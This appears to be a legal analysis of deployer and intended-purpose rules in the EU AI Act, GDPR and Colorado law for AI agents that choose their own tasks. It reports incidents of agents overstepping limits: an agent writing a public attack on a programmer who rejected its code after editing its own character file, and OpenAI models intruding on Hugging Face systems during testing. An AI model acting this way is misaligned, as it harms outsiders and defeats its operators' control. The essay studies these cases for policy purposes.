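# Who counts as the deployer when an AI agent chooses its own tasks

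## AI agents, the people behind them, and rules that depend on use

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email, databases or payments. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent told to fill a vacancy can write the advertisement, post it, read the applications and phone the candidates it ranks highest. Companies use agents in customer service, recruitment, accounting, programming and marketing, and at least one company has let them run entire shops.

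Many laws on AI attach their duties to a use, such as ranking job applicants, and to the people who chose that use. This works better when a company buys a CV-ranking tool to rank CVs than when it gives an AI agent a broad commercial goal and the agent begins ranking people to reach it. In the second case, possibly none of the people who built, sold or switched on the agent chose the ranking. Which of them is legally responsible depends on concepts (deployer, intended purpose, authority, fault, defect) that legislators and courts mostly shaped with human choices in mind.

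### From one instruction to many actions

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act) does not define an AI agent. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents, though it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, regard the omission as deliberate because the Act regulates AI systems, not particular software designs.

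A person states a goal once. The model breaks it into ordered sub-tasks and works through them in a loop. For each sub-task, it calls a tool, for example to query a database, send an email or change a booking. Surrounding software, called scaffolding, passes the call to the outside service and returns the result. The model compares the result with the plan, then carries on, tries again, changes approach or hands the matter to a person. Nannini and colleagues identify five traits in this process: planning, the use of external tools, intermediate steps without a human approval for each, changes to the outside world, and adaptation to feedback. Depending on the set-up, an agent may need approval for every action, some actions or none.

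Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, grades them on five levels, partly by who decides when the agent acts and who decides how. "How" covers a lot of ground, though. It takes in the wording of an email and also a decision to start hiring staff. For legal purposes it helps to separate four degrees of choice:

- An agent chooses steps when a person has fixed the task and the agent settles the order and the details. Told to refund an order, it looks up the purchase, issues the refund and drafts the message.
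- It chooses tools when it also picks among the means at its disposal, for instance by writing a small program to search the invoices instead of opening them one by one.
- It chooses subgoals when it sets itself intermediate aims in pursuit of the goal that a person gave it.
- It chooses new standing tasks or further agents when it sets up work that continues by itself, such as a weekly check or a second agent with its own job.

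When an agent chooses only steps and tools, the person who instructed it can usually recognise the result as what they asked for. This becomes unreliable when the agent also chooses subgoals. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent named Luna. The owners gave Luna 100,000 dollars, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna then advertised jobs, held interviews and hired people. The company explained that "Luna knew that she needed them", according to the trade news site Blooloop.

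That account comes from Andon Labs, which has an interest in a striking demonstration. The company had also told Luna to do "whatever it wanted" with the premises, so the hiring was consistent with its instructions. Still, if the account is right, no person chose to use the software for recruitment. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the two shop workers are nevertheless formally employees of Andon Labs.

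Standing tasks loosen the tie to a human instruction further, because a clock or an incoming message triggers the agent's actions. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a programmer's account of an episode in February 2026, describes such a set-up in unusual detail. An agent called MJ Rathbun had offered code to a widely used programming library. The programmer rejected it, and a 1,100-word attack on the programmer then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent's anonymous operator later wrote that they had told it to create and manage its own recurring reminders for almost everything. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

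Nobody can fully check this, since the only activity logs cover the agent's public actions on a code-sharing site. The programmer estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. Although the programmer was the target of the attack, decent evidence supports these estimates. The code, the attack and a later apology all fell within one continuous stretch of 59 hours, and the research and long posts came faster than a person could have produced them by hand.

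Lichtenberg describes a café in which a lead agent works with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. This division of labour appears to come from the system's design rather than the lead agent, but it still means that one agent can pass a task to another without a person in between.

Nannini and colleagues would disagree with part of this. In a footnote, they dismiss as science fiction any system that changes its own goals or field of use with no outside control. The Rathbun episode gives some reason to doubt them about goals. The agent had permission to rewrite the file that described its character, and the operator did not know when certain lines, including "Don't stand down", had been added or changed. Whether an agent has changed its field of use depends largely on how broadly the field is defined. Luna kept running a shop, but it moved from retail into recruitment,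 which the AI Act treats as a separate field. An agent can therefore enter a regulated field by pursuing a subgoal, even if its original goal stays the same.

### The people in the chain

A typical AI agent involves several people or firms. A model maker trains the underlying model. A system provider turns the model into a product by adding scaffolding, tools and an interface. A deployer uses the product in its own organisation, where a user, often an employee, types the instructions. An affected person, perhaps a job applicant or a passer-by, may never learn that an agent was involved. One firm can fill several of these roles.

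The AI Act defines terms for only some of the people behind an AI agent. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Both the model maker and the firm that sells the finished agent are therefore providers, but Nannini and colleagues stress that they have different obligations, one set for the model and another for the system. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity.

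The final Article 3 does not define the individual user or the affected person, although its definition of AI literacy mentions "affected persons". The Commission's original proposal called the deployer the "user". Yesiltuna (2026) records attempts during the negotiations to add end users, end recipients and affected persons to the definitions. For example, the Parliament's environment and health committee wanted to separate users from end recipients because doctors and patients use a medical system differently and can do different things with it. The Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined affected persons as those "subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system".

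Harm is hard to trace to its source when many firms contribute to an AI system, which Interface calls the "many hands problem". Different firms may select the data, train the model, adjust it, write the scaffolding and design the interface, and an injured person may be unable to show whose work contributed to the harm. Agents that delegate to other agents, or to people, add more parties who might be responsible. Interface argues that deployers often bear the legal burden unjustly because they have less power in contract negotiations. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that agents widen the existing gaps in what each party knows. A model maker typically cannot see the deployer's databases and working habits, while the deployer knows little about how the model behaved in testing.

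### Rules that depend on use

A use-based rule imposes duties according to how an AI system is used, not how capable it is or who built it. The main alternative is a capability-based rule, and the AI Act contains both kinds. Under the Act, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have extra duties if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) or if the Commission designates the model, regardless of how the model is later used.

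The Act regulates AI systems, as opposed to models, mainly according to their use. It bans some practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. It permits high-risk systems on strict conditions covering risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It imposes lighter transparency duties on systems that interact with people or generate content. For the remaining systems, it requires little beyond a general duty on firms to support their staff's understanding of AI.

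Technically similar agents can fall into different tiers. Nannini and colleagues note that the vast majority of agents share one basic design, a language model that calls tools. An agent that answers customers' queries and processes refunds has to meet the transparency rules. If a company integrates the same agent into credit decisions, it becomes high-risk. An agent that screens CVs is also high-risk. On their analysis, an agent's tier depends on the domain, the kind of external action it takes and whose rights the action affects.

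A system can qualify as high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under the product-safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or because its use is listed in Annex III. *Annex III*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Nearly every entry contains the phrase "intended to be used". One employment entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people. Another covers systems for making decisions on the terms, promotion or termination of working relationships, for allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating workers. A system listed in Annex III can be exempt from high-risk status if it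 poses no significant risk and its provider documents that assessment.

The European Commission's *Employment* page justifies the employment entries by the danger that AI systems perpetuate historical discrimination and that monitoring undermines workers' privacy. Neither danger depends on anyone's intentions. An applicant whom an agent ranks unfairly is harmed just as much if nobody meant the agent to rank applicants. A rule triggered by intended use can therefore fail to cover the harms that justify it, and this is more likely when an agent picks its own subgoals.

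The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Much of the rest of the AI Act is in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 February 2025 as the start date for the definitions and the original prohibitions, and 2 August 2026 for the transparency rules.

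The same amending law does mention "Agentic AI", in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. The code helps define which types of system such a body may assess, but it places no duty on those who sell or use agents.

### Four premises

Interface observes that rules for particular uses work for systems confined to a single domain and become harder to apply to general-purpose AI, which can operate in many. The difficulty goes back to an assumption that use-based rules make about how a use comes about. It has four parts:

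1. Someone specifies the use in advance.
2. That someone is a person or firm in the chain.
3. Actual use stays close to the specified use.
4. Any departure is some person's act.

In a related analysis, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on unstated assumptions that AI systems have clear bounds at deployment, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be assigned according to well-defined human roles. They consider these assumptions workable for many conventional systems but "brittle" for agents.

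Under the EU Act, the provider specifies a system's intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, and the deployer decides how the system is actually used. Actual use could differ from the intended purpose long before agents existed, for instance when an office bought software to transcribe meetings and then used it to grade employees. In that case premise 3 fails but premise 4 still holds, because a person at the office chose the new use. When an agent adopts grading as a subgoal, there may be no person who chose that use.

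The 2026 amendments contain an example of each approach. From 2 December 2026, they ban certain uses of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, and the European Union's recitals, the explanatory part of the law, expressly exclude accidental generation. For providers, the ban does not always depend on a chosen use. It also covers a provider that never intended such images, if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of its system and reasonable safeguards are missing.

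Premise 4 can be defended even for agents, on the argument that whoever gives software a broad goal and the means to pursue it has chosen whatever the software does along the way. That is often false as a description of what anyone decided, but it works as a rule for attributing the software's actions to a person. Such a rule would help injured people and may well be good policy, but a legislature or court has to adopt it before anyone can rely on it.

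### The running example

An invented furniture retailer licenses a general-purpose AI agent, able to serve many purposes, from a vendor. The vendor built the agent on another company's model. An operations manager at the retailer tells the agent to cut delivery complaints by a third, and the retailer gives it access to email, shift schedules and fleet records. The agent then does three things that nobody asked for:

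- (a) It scores the retailer's drivers and reassigns their shifts.
- (b) It signs a year's contract with a courier.
- (c) It cancels a brake service, after which a van injures a pedestrian.

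## Who is a deployer under the EU AI Act

The key words in the AI Act's definition of a deployer, in Article 3(4), are "using an AI system under its authority". The furniture retailer seems to fit them because it put the agent to work in its own business and no outsider sets the agent's goals. It is less clear whether the retailer was "using" the agent to score drivers when nobody there had thought of doing so.

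### From "user" to "deployer"

The European Parliament replaced the original proposal's "user" with "deployer". According to a justification Yesiltuna quotes from the legislative records, "deployer" was the AI community's own term, and "user" would clash with other laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR point is odd, since that law does not define "user" and the word appears only three times, all in its recitals. Yesiltuna sees more benefit from the change in product law. EU rules on medical devices, machinery and market surveillance already used the terms "user", "professional user" and "end user", so another "user" in the AI Act would have invited confusion.

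Replacing "user" with "deployer" did not change the test. A draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, would have changed it slightly. It defined the user as the body "under whose authority the system is used", so a body with that authority could qualify even if someone or something else used the system. Under the final wording, the deployer must itself use the system. A lawyer for the retailer might rely on that difference, though the negotiators were probably not thinking about software that picks its own tasks.

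The terms for "deployer" in some of the other language versions slightly suggest someone who is responsible for a system more than someone who operates it, and all 24 versions are equally authentic. Yesiltuna translates the Spanish term as "responsible for deployment" and the Croatian one as "the subject that introduces the system". The Dutch term copies the structure of the Dutch word for a data controller. However, a court would give more weight to the definition itself than to these names.

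### Using a system without choosing its tasks

The case for calling the retailer a deployer starts with the wording of Article 3(4), which says that a deployer uses "an AI system". The definition doesn't mention tasks or who chooses them, so a firm that uses an agent is its deployer, whatever the agent goes on to do. The definition of an AI system supports this reading. In the European Commission's published text, it covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that pursue "explicit or implicit objectives". It would be strange if the autonomy that helps bring a system within the Act also left it without a deployer.

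The Act does not define "use", but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the word a broad meaning that covers any moment after the system has reached the market or gone into service. Use can include building the system into a firm's services and processes. On that reading, the retailer began using the agent when it connected the agent to email, shift schedules and fleet records, and was still using it when the agent turned to the drivers.

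The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that providers must design agents that deal with people so that they disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting, including when they negotiate contracts or make purchases. This is a smaller piece of evidence, but the Commission evidently assumes that each agent acts for someone.

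The argument against counting the retailer as the deployer for driver scoring is that using a system for a task involves deciding to do so, and nobody at the retailer decided to use the agent to score drivers. The European Commission's account of "authority" gives this some support. In 2025 the Commission described authority as assuming responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for the manner of its actual use. In July 2026 it added that a deployer needs no technical control as long as it "takes the decision for what purposes and how to use" the system.

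It may also be unfair to penalize a company heavily for something that no person chose. The Act bans AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Suppose the agent had scored drivers partly on their tone of voice in recorded calls. For the purposes of the bans, the European Commission counts any misuse as use, whether or not it was foreseeable, so the company could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

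Even so, the broad reading seems better. The retailer chose a purpose (fewer complaints) and a manner of use (letting the agent choose its own tasks, with access to the shift schedules). The objection holds only if the purpose must be as specific as "scoring drivers", and the guidelines do not require that much detail. They also use the authority test to decide which of several people is the deployer. When an agent picks its own task, there is no other candidate, so under a strict test no one would be the deployer. The fairness point is a good reason for a regulator to set a low fine, but a weaker reason to conclude that the system had no deployer.

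Neither set of guidelines is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the matter. In practice, the objection may soon stop applying, because once a manager notices the scores and leaves the agent running, a person has decided to use it for scoring.

### What the Article 26 duties take for granted

Deployers have few duties unless their system is high-risk, because the main ones, in Article 26, apply only to high-risk systems. According to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), by the think tank CERRE, these deployers must monitor the system, follow the provider's instructions, report serious incidents and share performance data. They must also assign human oversight and keep the automatic logs that they control. The European Commission adds that they must tell people when a high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them.

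Some of these duties make sense only if the deployer already knows what the system is doing:

| Duty | What the deployer needs to know | If the agent chose the use itself |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Which uses the instructions cover | The deployer may depart from them unawares, or find that they never mention the task |
| Assign human oversight | What kind of decision the overseer will have to check | Someone can watch the agent in general, but a delivery manager may not recognise a biased score |
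| Monitor the system | What normal operation looks like | Still possible, and perhaps how the deployer finds out |
| Keep logs | Almost nothing about the use | The logs can show what the agent did, whatever its aim |
| Report serious incidents | That a certain kind of harm has happened | Little changes, because the definition depends on outcomes such as death or a breach of fundamental rights law |
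| Tell the people affected | Who they are and what the system decides about them | The deployer cannot do this before it discovers the use |

The duty to follow instructions depends most on knowing what the system will be used for. Article 3 defines instructions for use as the provider's information on, in particular, the system's intended purpose and proper use. A vendor could write an instruction that does not require predicting the task, such as "do not let the agent make decisions about staff", but it would help only if the deployer had some technical means of enforcing it.

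A deployer who monitors the agent can discover the scoring and then meet the other duties. But Article 26 requires monitoring only of systems that already count as high-risk, so a firm that believes it has an ordinary complaints agent has no Article 26 duty to look for the use that might make the agent high-risk. It may have other reasons to look, such as the risk of a negligence claim.

### Hard cases

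Many firms rent an agent that runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can update it or switch it off. The customer is still the deployer under the European Commission's test, because authority does not require technical control. But a customer that buys a result and leaves the means to someone else is not a deployer. The Commission gives the example of a company that orders an advertisement from an agency without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI. Likewise, if the retailer handed its whole complaints department to a contractor that ran agents on its own terms, the contractor would be the deployer.

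Arrangements in between are harder to classify. For example, if the vendor's staff adjust the agent's goals each week and the customer approves them, the vendor might be a deployer as well as the provider. But Article 3 has no category of joint deployers equivalent to joint controllers in data protection law.

Employees who act under their employer's instructions and control are not separate deployers, and an employer remains the deployer if it brings in contractors to operate the system on its behalf. A clerk who uses the company's agent is therefore not its deployer. But a clerk who connects a privately paid agent to the work mailbox against company policy probably is, because the clerk made the decision to deploy it and the definition's exception for personal non-professional activity does not cover an agent doing the clerk's job. If the agent were high-risk, the clerk would owe duties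 designed for organisations, such as assigning someone to oversee it. If managers know about the agent and allow its use to continue, the employer will find it much harder to deny being the deployer.

The exception depends on the activity, so an agent can take its owner outside it by changing what it does. The European Commission treats an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it. Suppose a student asks an agent to sell some old furniture, and the agent sells it, then starts buying similar pieces cheaply and reselling them every week. Under the Commission's test, the student is now engaged in a professional activity and is a deployer, even though they never decided to go into business. The immediate consequences are small because reselling furniture is not a high-risk use. But if the agent advertised the furniture with deepfakes, the student would have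 to disclose them, as the Act requires of deployers.

The exception for personal activity can also leave someone harmed by an agent with no deployer to complain about. If MJ Rathbun's operator ran it purely as a hobby, the operator was not its deployer when it attacked the programmer. The European Commission never regards crime as purely personal, even when nobody profits, so the exception does not cover it. It is unclear how this applies when an agent does something that would be criminal if its operator had intended it.

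A retailer's agent may create or hire other agents, and the retailer's decision to deploy the first agent may not cover them all. If the agent starts a sub-agent inside the same product, the retailer is still using one AI system, now with more parts. If it signs up for another vendor's agent, there is a second system that no person decided to deploy, and who counts as its deployer depends largely on what the first agent signed up for. If the first agent opens an account in the retailer's name and uses it to give the second agent goals, the retailer is in the same position as any customer using a hosted agent. If it instead buys a finished service from a firm that happens to use agents, that firm is the deployer, as in the advertising example.

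People affected by such a chain may see little of it. The European Commission says the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI does not cover background exchanges between AI systems if the output is not meant to reach a person.

The definition fails altogether when a company has ceased to exist but its agent, on a prepaid account, keeps sending invoices. Article 3(4) requires a person or body that is using the system, and there is none left. While the company is being wound up, it still exists and someone can decide on its behalf to stop the agent. Afterwards the hosting firm may be the only one able to do so. But if a deployer does not need technical control, having technical control is hardly enough to make the host one. A host that discovered the agent and kept it running for its own benefit might become the deployer. A host that simply failed to notice probably would not. (An operator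 who exists but whom nobody can identify is a different problem, one of tracing.)

### Developers testing their own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity testing intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) treats the intrusion as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI had built the models and was running them for its own ends, so in ordinary language it was using them under its own authority. But it was probably not their deployer under the AI Act, for two reasons.

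One is the European Commission's account of "use", which begins only after a system has reached the market or gone into service. A firm can put a system into service by supplying it to itself, but only "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", and a test of what a model can do is not normally that. The other is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before the system or model reaches that stage. (OpenAI is also an American company, so the Act would reach it as a deployer only if it were established or located in the EU or the system's output were used there.)

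Küsters, of the think tank CEP, reaches a similar conclusion about reporting in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. The main model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so the incident probably falls under Article 2(8). Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to report serious incidents only for models already on the market. Küsters calls this reporting gap structural because the most demanding tests take place before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

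The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission gives the example of a municipality that tests facial recognition in the streets during carnival, with volunteers. Such a test must comply with the Act or with its special regime for real-world trials. One could argue that any test that affects a stranger's computers takes place in real-world conditions, whatever the tester intended.

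That argument does not fit the Act's wording well. Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather reliable data. The municipality chose the street, but by OpenAI's account, nobody at the company chose to run a test on Hugging Face. The limit on the exclusion therefore also seems to depend on a human plan, so a test that goes wrong in an unplanned way may remain outside the Act even when it harms outsiders. The exclusion removes only duties under the AI Act and gives no protection against other laws on computer intrusion or damage.

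A developer can be the deployer of an agent that it never sells. Apollo Research, in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it, and regards automated AI research as one of its most consequential uses. A laboratory that has its agent write production code is using the agent, and the European Commission says that a company that develops a system and then uses it is both provider and deployer. It is hard to say when testing ends, especially if a laboratory evaluates an agent by giving it real work.

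### Two other definitions

Data protection law assigns responsibility according to who makes certain decisions. Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes this as deciding the "why" and the "how". The controller makes the overarching decisions, such as which types of data to collect and what to use them for. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, can make only day-to-day decisions, such as which hardware to use.

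This test is harder to apply to self-directed agents than Article 3(4) is, because its definition includes the choice of purpose. Bristows, a law firm, sees difficulty "even at this first hurdle" when the agent decides the purposes and means. An agent that turns delivery records into a performance score appears to have made an overarching decision. In its 2026 report on agents, the UK regulator includes the allocation of controller and processor roles among the new risks, as SCL noted in *ICO issues report on agentic AI*, but maintains that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy.

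The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, is more categorical. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it treats an agent as a technical means of processing, and attributes the processing to whoever deploys the agent and determines its purposes and essential means. An agent therefore cannot itself be the controller. This does not fully answer Bristows' question, because the AEPD assumes that some person determined the purpose. A simpler argument for the retailer's case is that it was already the controller of its drivers' shift records, so the scoring can naturally be treated as a new purpose adopted within its own processing.

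The European Commission's 2026 wording describes authority in terms of deciding "for what purposes and how", which is close to the GDPR's test for a controller. If courts took this wording literally, the AI Act's definition of a deployer would raise the same difficulty as the GDPR test, which it had largely avoided.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated "high-risk" systems, but the state repealed and replaced it in May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines a deployer as a person doing business in the state who "deploys" a covered automated decision-making technology, but it does not define "deploys". Technology is covered if it "is used to materially influence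 a consequential decision", such as one about someone's employment, credit or housing.

Coverage therefore depends on what the technology does. If the retailer operated in Colorado, it could not avoid the law by showing that it never meant the agent to judge drivers. It might have a better argument that the agent's decisions are of a kind the law excludes. "Routine scheduling" does not count unless it materially influences matters such as eligibility or pay, so the law probably covers cutting a low-scoring driver's paid hours but not moving a driver from Tuesday to Thursday.

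Some of the duties still depend on knowing the use in advance. A deployer must give notice before it uses the technology to influence a decision, although a prominent standing notice is enough. Other duties can be met after an unexpected use. The deployer has 30 days to explain an adverse outcome, and must then offer human review on request where commercially reasonable. In discrimination cases, the statute also shields developers from liability for uses that they did not intend, document, market, configure or contract for, but it does not limit deployers' liability for their own acts in the same way. If an employer's agent starts judging staff without being assigned to, the employer could therefore face a claim from which the developer is protected.

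### The retailer and its drivers

For act (a), the scoring of drivers, the operations manager is not a separate deployer, because the manager acted for the retailer and under its control. The vendor is the agent's provider, and hosting the agent would not make the vendor its deployer. The company that trained the underlying model has even less claim to be the deployer, since it has no say over how the retailer uses the agent. The drivers are affected persons.

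That leaves the retailer, which on the better reading is the deployer. It decided to use the agent in its business and gave it a commercial goal and access to the shift schedules. This is true whether or not anyone chose the scoring. The retailer's best counter-argument is that it deployed a tool for reducing complaints, not for evaluating staff, but Article 3(4) attaches the role to the system as a whole rather than to each task.

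The drivers may gain little from the retailer being the deployer. If the agent is high-risk, then once the duties apply, the retailer should have someone competent oversee the scores and should tell the drivers that an AI system is helping to decide about them. If the agent is not high-risk, Article 26 gives the drivers no protection. Whether it is high-risk depends on the phrase "intended to be used" in Annex III, and the retailer's status as deployer does not determine whether anyone intended the agent to judge drivers.

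## Intended purpose and who fixes it

Nobody at the furniture retailer intended the agent to score drivers, but Annex III refers to the purpose the provider intended. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose this way and looks to the provider's documents to establish it. Whether the retailer's agent is high-risk can therefore depend on a brochure that the vendor wrote months before the operations manager typed an instruction.

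### The definition, piece by piece

Article 3(12) combines four elements:

- Intended purpose is a use, including "the specific context and conditions of use". "Scheduling" is only part of a purpose. "Scheduling warehouse shifts, with a supervisor approving each rota" comes closer to a whole one.
- The intention must be the provider's. A deployer's plans do not count, and neither do the model maker's unless it also provides the system.
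- The provider must have specified the use in information that it supplies. A private hope that customers will use a product for recruitment is not an intended purpose, and a private reservation does not cancel a promise in an advertisement.
- The information can be in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales materials and statements, or in the technical documentation. An enthusiastic sales presentation can therefore widen a purpose that the engineers had described narrowly.

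Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse, as Nannini and colleagues note, but foreseeable misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk. A vendor that expects customers to shortlist job applicants with its chatbot therefore has a motive to leave shortlisting out of its product description.

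Tasks that an agent chooses for itself don't fit this definition well. If the agent decides to score drivers, no person has misused it, and it may not have interacted with any other system. A court would probably treat setting a broad goal as the human behaviour that led to the scoring, but the drafters seem to have pictured a person using a tool for the wrong purpose.

Actual use is a third concept. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) equate "intended to be used", the phrase in Annex III, with the intended purpose as the provider defines it. A system can be high-risk before anyone uses it, because the provider has to classify it before marketing it or putting it into service. If the intended purpose includes no use listed in Annex III, the system is not high-risk under that annex, even if a customer uses it for a listed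 purpose. The transcription software that an office used to grade employees had the intended purpose of transcribing meetings. Grading was the actual use, and perhaps a foreseeable misuse.

### From intended purpose to high-risk status

The provider makes the classification itself, in this order:

1. It checks that the product is an AI system under Article 3(1), which most agents are.
2. It establishes the intended purpose from its own materials.
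3. It compares that purpose with the two routes in Article 6, which cover regulated products under Annex I and the listed uses in Annex III. The Annex III list is exhaustive, but one listed use among many purposes is enough.
4. If the purpose includes a listed use, the provider can look for an exemption under Article 6(3).
5. If it claims an exemption, it documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database.

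A system can qualify for the exemption if it is meant to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. It can never qualify if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as reliability or performance at work.

The European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" when a system is compared with the uses listed in Annex III. Human oversight does not affect that comparison, so a provider cannot take a recruitment agent out of Annex III by requiring a manager to approve each decision. National authorities can review a provider's classification, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

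Nannini and colleagues advise agent providers to ask what deployers will use the agent for and which uses are foreseeable, rather than whether the technology is high-risk. This is sensible advice for most products, but it assumes that deployers choose the uses. The provider of a self-directed agent also has to ask what tasks the agent will choose without the deployer. The exemptions, too, depend on what a system "is intended to" do.

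### The draft guidelines of May 2026

Gardhouse and colleagues write that, until recently, it was unclear whether a provider could avoid high-risk status by describing its agent's use as outside Annex III, or whether authorities could look at how people actually used the agent. They say the draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, provide "much-needed clarity".

Under paragraph 12, if a provider describes a general-purpose system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses in its materials, the European Commission will deem the system's intended purpose to include those uses, which makes it high-risk. This applies in particular where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or positioning in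 effect promote it. Providers should describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all their materials.

The law firm DLA Piper takes nearly the opposite position in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). It says that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines the tool's intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. The firm thinks the draft largely confirms this and treats paragraph 12 as a nuance. Its position is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which names the provider. Paragraph 12 also seems to contradict the position rather than qualify it, because if broad marketing makes an agent high-risk, the provider's duties exist before any user has chosen what to do with the agent.

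If users define the intended purpose and no user chose to score the retailer's drivers, then scoring them was not part of anyone's intended purpose. Under paragraph 12, however, scoring can be part of the vendor's intended purpose.

Capability alone does not make a system high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a system meant for comparing tenders, which does not become a recruitment system just because it is "theoretically capable" of choosing an offer from a self-employed person. However, the system must not in fact end up judging the person instead of the proposal. That condition concerns what the system does, whereas the rest of the test concerns what the provider wrote, and the draft does not explain how the two fit together. (It could matter for the retailer's courier contract if the courier is a one-person business.)

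The draft guidelines were due in February 2026, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the European Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The final version will not bind courts, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow it, so a vendor that classifies its agent differently should be ready to explain why.

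### Several systems treated as one

An agent is often more than one AI system. The retailer's agent could consist of a lead agent, a second agent that reads delivery records and another firm's AI scheduling tool, none of which evaluates drivers by itself. The European Commission proposes to treat several AI systems within a larger one as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This would stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. Functions that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to a high-risk purpose would not count as part of the single system.

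The proposal also covers agentic systems that interact through linked actions, if the linked parts together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons calls the single-system approach "a particularly helpful signal" for agents. The approach should help against a vendor that sells scoring and scheduling as separate modules. It helps less if the agent itself connected the delivery records to the scheduling tool, because the linked parts must still serve an intended high-risk purpose, and finding one means checking the provider's documents.

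The draft is stricter about exemptions. It denies the Article 6(3) exemption to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", and the passage does not require the linked parts to influence any decision. On a literal reading, a module that only sorts job applications by date could lose its exemption because it belongs to an agent. The passage also cites a paragraph about natural persons, apparently by mistake, so its wording may well change.

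*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety test for agents, infers from the treatment of linked systems that all general-purpose models could become high-risk. In its example, an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. Although the employee started the high-risk use, the paper assigns the provider's duties to the agent's maker, arguing that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose.

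This goes further than the draft. The proposal on linked systems covers systems, not the models inside them, and it requires an intended high-risk purpose. The remark about human involvement comes from a passage about human oversight, not about who chose the use. The paper's conclusion about the agent's maker could still be right, but paragraph 12 supports it better. If the maker marketed the agent for general office work and excluded nothing, filtering applications was already part of the agent's intended purpose.

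### Attributing every unexcluded use to the provider

Use-based rules assume that someone specifies a use in advance (premise 1) and that whoever does so is a person or firm in the chain (premise 2). Paragraph 12 preserves both premises by treating a general description as specifying every use it could cover. On this view, the vendor specified driver scoring when it sold an agent for all kinds of business tasks, regardless of whether a manager or the agent later chose that task.

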